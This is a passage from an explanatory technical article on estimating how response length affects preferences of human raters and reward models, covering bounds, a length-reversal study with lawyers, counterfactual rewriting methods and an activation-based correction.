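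The raters who use length only to break ties would violate the assumption. In that example, the longer response wins 30% of the time when it is worse, 80% when the two are equally good, and 70% when it is better, so improving it from equal to better would lower its win rate. This could happen if a visible difference in content makes raters read closely, and close readers disagree about which content they prefer. The true win rate at equal quality, 80%, would lie outside the range of 30% to 70%.

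Errors in the quality measure mainly make the lower limit unreliable. In the earlier example of a noisy rubric scorer, a response that is 200 words longer wins 70% of the time because it is truly one point better, even when the scorer rates it as worse. An analyst who trusts the scores would take 70% as both the lower and the upper limit, although the true win rate at equal quality is 50%. The upper limit is still correct, but the lower one comes entirely from scoring errors.

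A rubric can also reward things that raters dislike. If it gives a point for every caveat and raters find caveats tiresome, a higher score may lower a response's chance of winning, and neither limit would then be guaranteed to hold.

### Reweighting old comparisons or writing new ones

Rebalancing the existing comparisons cannot supply missing combinations of length and quality. Inverse-probability weighting counts each comparison in inverse proportion to how likely its arrangement was. In the example with ten discordant comparisons, each ordinary comparison would count 1.01 times and each discordant one 100 times. The two groups would then have equal total weight, but the discordant group would still contain only ten choices. If the discordant arrangement never occurred, there would be no discordant comparisons to weight. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable* (2025) therefore lists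 overlap among the conditions that these estimators need. Discarding comparisons until the longer response wins half of them has the same limitation.

Pairing existing responses in new ways can add combinations, but someone still has to choose the better response in each new pair. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward model training cannot always distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for a superficial feature such as length. The proof uses an argument like the one about the three scoring rules.

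Their remedy is the method mentioned earlier, which labels responses written for other prompts as losers and labels two such responses as tied, whatever their lengths. The method raised a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 80.6% to 84.2%, but the winners are still chosen by a rule rather than by raters.

A developer who lacks comparisons between equally good responses of different lengths can create them by having someone pad a response and asking raters to choose between the two versions. This works only if someone can write the missing response, which rules out a thorough answer in 40 words. But a writer can nearly always make the weaker response in a comparison longer.

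### Reversing the lengths in the legal dataset

Yang and colleagues did this with their legal documents. They invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already judged, but with a new version of the weaker document. The excellent document stayed the same. The model that had written the weaker one wrote it again with the same settings, but with an added instruction to aim for a particular number of words. If the excellent document had E words and the original weaker document had B, the target was:

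T = 2E − B

For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the new version of the weaker one would have about 2,200, making it 700 words longer than the excellent document instead of 700 words shorter. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document. If a version didn't qualify, they adjusted the requested number of words and tried again.

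The lawyers saw each pair in random order. The researchers stopped after 300 judgments from 12 lawyers and matched each to the same lawyer's judgment of the original pair.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document won, original lengths | Excellent document won, reversed lengths | Drop in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
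| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The excellent documents' win rate fell to 43.7%, which suggests that the lawyers responded to both the intended quality and length. It would have stayed at about 70.3% if they had responded only to the intended quality, and fallen to 29.7% if they had responded only to which document was longer.

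To divide the credit, Yang and colleagues use a simple model. Let Q be the number of percentage points that an excellent document gains from everything except length, and L the number it gains from being the longer one. They assume that being shorter costs it the same L points, and that Q stays the same:

original win rate = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

reversed win rate = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 points. Adding them gives 100 + 2Q = 114.0, so Q is 7.0 points. The 95% intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage, with an interval of roughly 44% to 94%. These intervals come from resampling the 12 lawyers and don't account for the possibility that several judgments concern the same task. With so few lawyers, they are probably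 too narrow.

Under this model, the longer of two equally good documents would win 63.3% of the time (50 + 13.3). The model is the same kind of assumption as a regression in which the effects of length and quality add up, but the data are much better because being longer is uncorrelated with being better across the 600 original and reversed judgments. If those judgments are independent, their effective sample size by the earlier formula is 600, compared with about 43 for the 1,530 original comparisons.

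### What the reversal establishes without the symmetric model

The longer document won 70.3% of the time when it was the excellent one and 56.3% of the time (100 − 43.7) when it was the weaker one. If better quality never hurts, the longer document should win between 56.3% and 70.3% of the time when quality is equal. This range doesn't require the effects to be symmetric.

The symmetric estimate of 63.3% is the midpoint of this range because the formula averages the two win rates, so its falling within the range doesn't independently support the symmetric model. Averaging the win rates in log-odds gives nearly the same answer, 63.6%.

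If the quality assumption holds, the lower limit matters more than the midpoint because it is above 50%, which would mean that these lawyers favoured longer documents even at equal quality. The evidence is not strong, however. If all 300 judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the lower limit would be about 51% to 62%, and allowing for repeated judgments by the same lawyers would probably extend it below 50%.

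We can also partly check the quality assumption by arranging the results according to how the longer document compared with the shorter one:

| Intended quality of the longer document | Win rate of the longer document |
|---|---|
| Two levels worse | 57.2% |
| One level worse | 55.0% |
| One level better | 64.2% |
| Two levels better | 74.4% |

The first two rows are in the wrong order, but the difference of about two points is well within sampling error. The length gaps also tend to be larger in comparisons between excellent and intermediate documents, which could help the longer document in the first row. So the table is consistent with the assumption but is a weak test of it.

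The bigger concern is whether the new versions were worse than the excellent documents. The prompt supports Yang and colleagues' warning, mentioned earlier, that regeneration may have changed quality. Its instructions were to be concise, avoid filler, and include only necessary information. A model that followed them while writing 2,200 words instead of 800 would have to add analysis.

This could invalidate the lower limit of 56.3%, which holds only if the new version is no better than the excellent document. Regeneration cannot affect the upper limit of 70.3%, because that limit comes from the original comparisons, but it still depends on the intended levels reflecting real quality.

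Keeping the rest of the symmetric model, we can calculate how the estimate would change if the new versions were better than intended:

| Quality of the new version | Q | L | Win rate of the longer document at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far below excellent as before | 7.0 | 13.3 | 63.3% |
| Half as far below | 9.3 | 11.0 | 61.0% |
| Equal to excellent | 14.0 | 6.3 | 56.3% |
| Better than excellent by 31% of the original gap | 20.3 | 0 | 50.0% |

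In the last row, length has no effect, and the lawyers preferred the better document both times. To rule this out, lawyers would have to check what the new versions contain, preferably without knowing which level each was meant to represent.

The lawyers' memories could bias the result in the other direction, because some may have recognised the excellent document and repeated their earlier choice. That would make the reversal look less effective than it was.

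### Rewritten pairs for training reward models

Scoring rewritten responses with a reward model costs almost nothing, so researchers have run much larger experiments on reward models than on human raters. These experiments measure how length affects a reward model's scores. That effect may differ from the effect of length on the raters who labeled the model's training data.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, start from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was the longer one. They had GPT-4o mini write two types of new response:

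- **Similar content, different length.** The model adds or removes filler, repeats or prunes sentences, and paraphrases.
- **Similar length, different content.** The model removes details, substitutes information, or replaces figurative expressions with literal ones.

This produced about 945,000 new pairs. A classifier then checked whether the intended feature had stayed the same and rejected only about 1% of the pairs, so either the rewriting was very accurate or the classifier was lenient.

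Kim and colleagues had a reward model score the original responses and rewritten versions with similar content but different lengths. They classified the original comparison as length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of the rewritten versions, which happened in 47% of cases. But a model that chose between the rewritten responses at random would also reverse its preference about half the time, so some of these reversals may be noise.

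They then used the reversals as training data. If the model had preferred a long response A to a shorter response B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length, they labelled B the winner of the new pair. No person judged the new pairs, and the method assumes that shortening A preserved its content and that the model's preference at equal length reflects quality.

After this training, a reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter response, and went from 48.6% to 50.6% on a general benchmark. Guessing would score 50% on both tests, so the model seems to have lost its bias towards length without clearly learning to recognise quality.

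The results were better when Kim and colleagues used the reward model to train a language model. Its answers were little more than half as long as those of a model trained with the original reward model, yet its raw win rate against a fixed competitor was higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. The training data may therefore be useful to developers even if the data don't measure how people respond to length.

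### Concise and verbose mathematics answers

Correctness is one part of quality that is easier to hold fixed in mathematics. Fein and colleagues tested how often five reward models scored the concise and verbose versions of a correct answer, described earlier, above the same incorrect answer. If a reward model's scores depended only on correctness, its accuracy would be the same for both versions.

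| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy, verbose answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was much longer. The four newer models, by contrast, were less likely to choose a correct answer once it became verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to discourage a preference for length.

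The verbose answers differed in more than length, though, because the prompt asked for more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context. If these additions never make a correct answer worse, the results still give one-sided bounds. The newer models' falls in accuracy understate how strongly they penalise length, because better explanations should have helped. DeBERTa's rise may overstate how strongly it rewards length, because some of it may come from the explanations.

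That reasoning fails if the additions introduced mistakes. A small language model wrote the longer versions, and the steps it added could be wrong even when the final answer stayed correct. The newer models' apparent bias against length could be partly a reasonable response to faulty explanations.

The last column shows the effect of a correction based on the same kind of pair. The researchers calculated the average difference between the reward models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its score, for verbose and concise correct answers. They then removed that component from the activations before the model calculated its reward. This narrowed the accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers in all five models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. On a broader benchmark, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

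The correction removes whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers. If they differ in explanation as well as length, it may remove some of the credit for explanation too.

### When rewriting changes more than length

Even with instructions to change nothing else, language models tend to tidy up the texts they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show that this can badly distort an estimate, and propose rewriting each response twice. To measure a reward model's response to length, starting from a short response, the method works as follows:

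1. Ask a language model to make the response longer.
2. Ask it to make the new version shorter again.
3. Compare the rewards for the two rewritten versions, ignoring the original.

For a response that starts out long, the first two steps are reversed. Both versions in the final comparison have been through the rewriter, so any polish it adds to both should cancel out.

One of their examples is an informal answer about the controls in first-person shooter games. The original received a reward of 0.117, the longer version 0.155, and the version shortened again 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests length added 0.038, but comparing the two rewritten versions suggests it added only about 0.007. Most of the apparent benefit remained after the answer was shortened again, probably because the rewriter had also cleaned up its grammar and style.

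Reber and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier that scores how positive a film review is, which should not depend much on the review's length. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The most extreme dataset contained 4,574 long positive reviews, 4,574 short negative ones, and no others, so the positivity assumption failed completely, as it does with the diagonal line. Simply comparing long and short reviews gave a large estimated effect of length, but double rewriting still gave an estimate near zero, because the rewriter supplied the short positive and long negative reviews that the dataset lacked.

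Double rewriting assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is lengthening or shortening a response, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of length. The first assumption is reasonable for typos, which the rewriter usually fixes either way. It is much less reasonable for content, because a model often adds information when it lengthens a text and removes it when it shortens one.

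Suppose that lengthening a response adds 0.2 to its reward through the extra words, 0.3 through new advice and 0.5 through better grammar. Comparing the original with the longer version gives an effect of 1.0. Double rewriting removes the 0.5 due to grammar, but if the second rewrite deletes the new advice, the estimate is still 0.5 instead of the 0.2 due to the extra words. The method removes side effects that both rewrites share, but not the difference in thoroughness, because one rewrite adds advice and the other deletes it.

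When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the estimated effects of length were much smaller than in simple comparisons. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from how people measure it. The problem with added content doesn't necessarily weaken that conclusion, because if the reward models valued the extra content, even the smaller estimates would overstate the effect of length alone.

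There is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so researchers have to read samples and judge for themselves. When a rewrite changes length, they need to check whether the longer version makes the same points as the shorter one.

The same idea could improve experiments with human raters. In the legal study, the researchers could generate another version of each weaker document with the new word-count instruction, but set the target to the document's original length. If the excellent document still won about 70% of the time, the added instruction would be unlikely to have changed the result by itself. This control would not show whether the longer version contained better analysis. To test that, a lawyer could list the points in the original weaker document, have the rewriter expand only those points, and ask another lawyer to confirm that nothing of substance had been added or lost.
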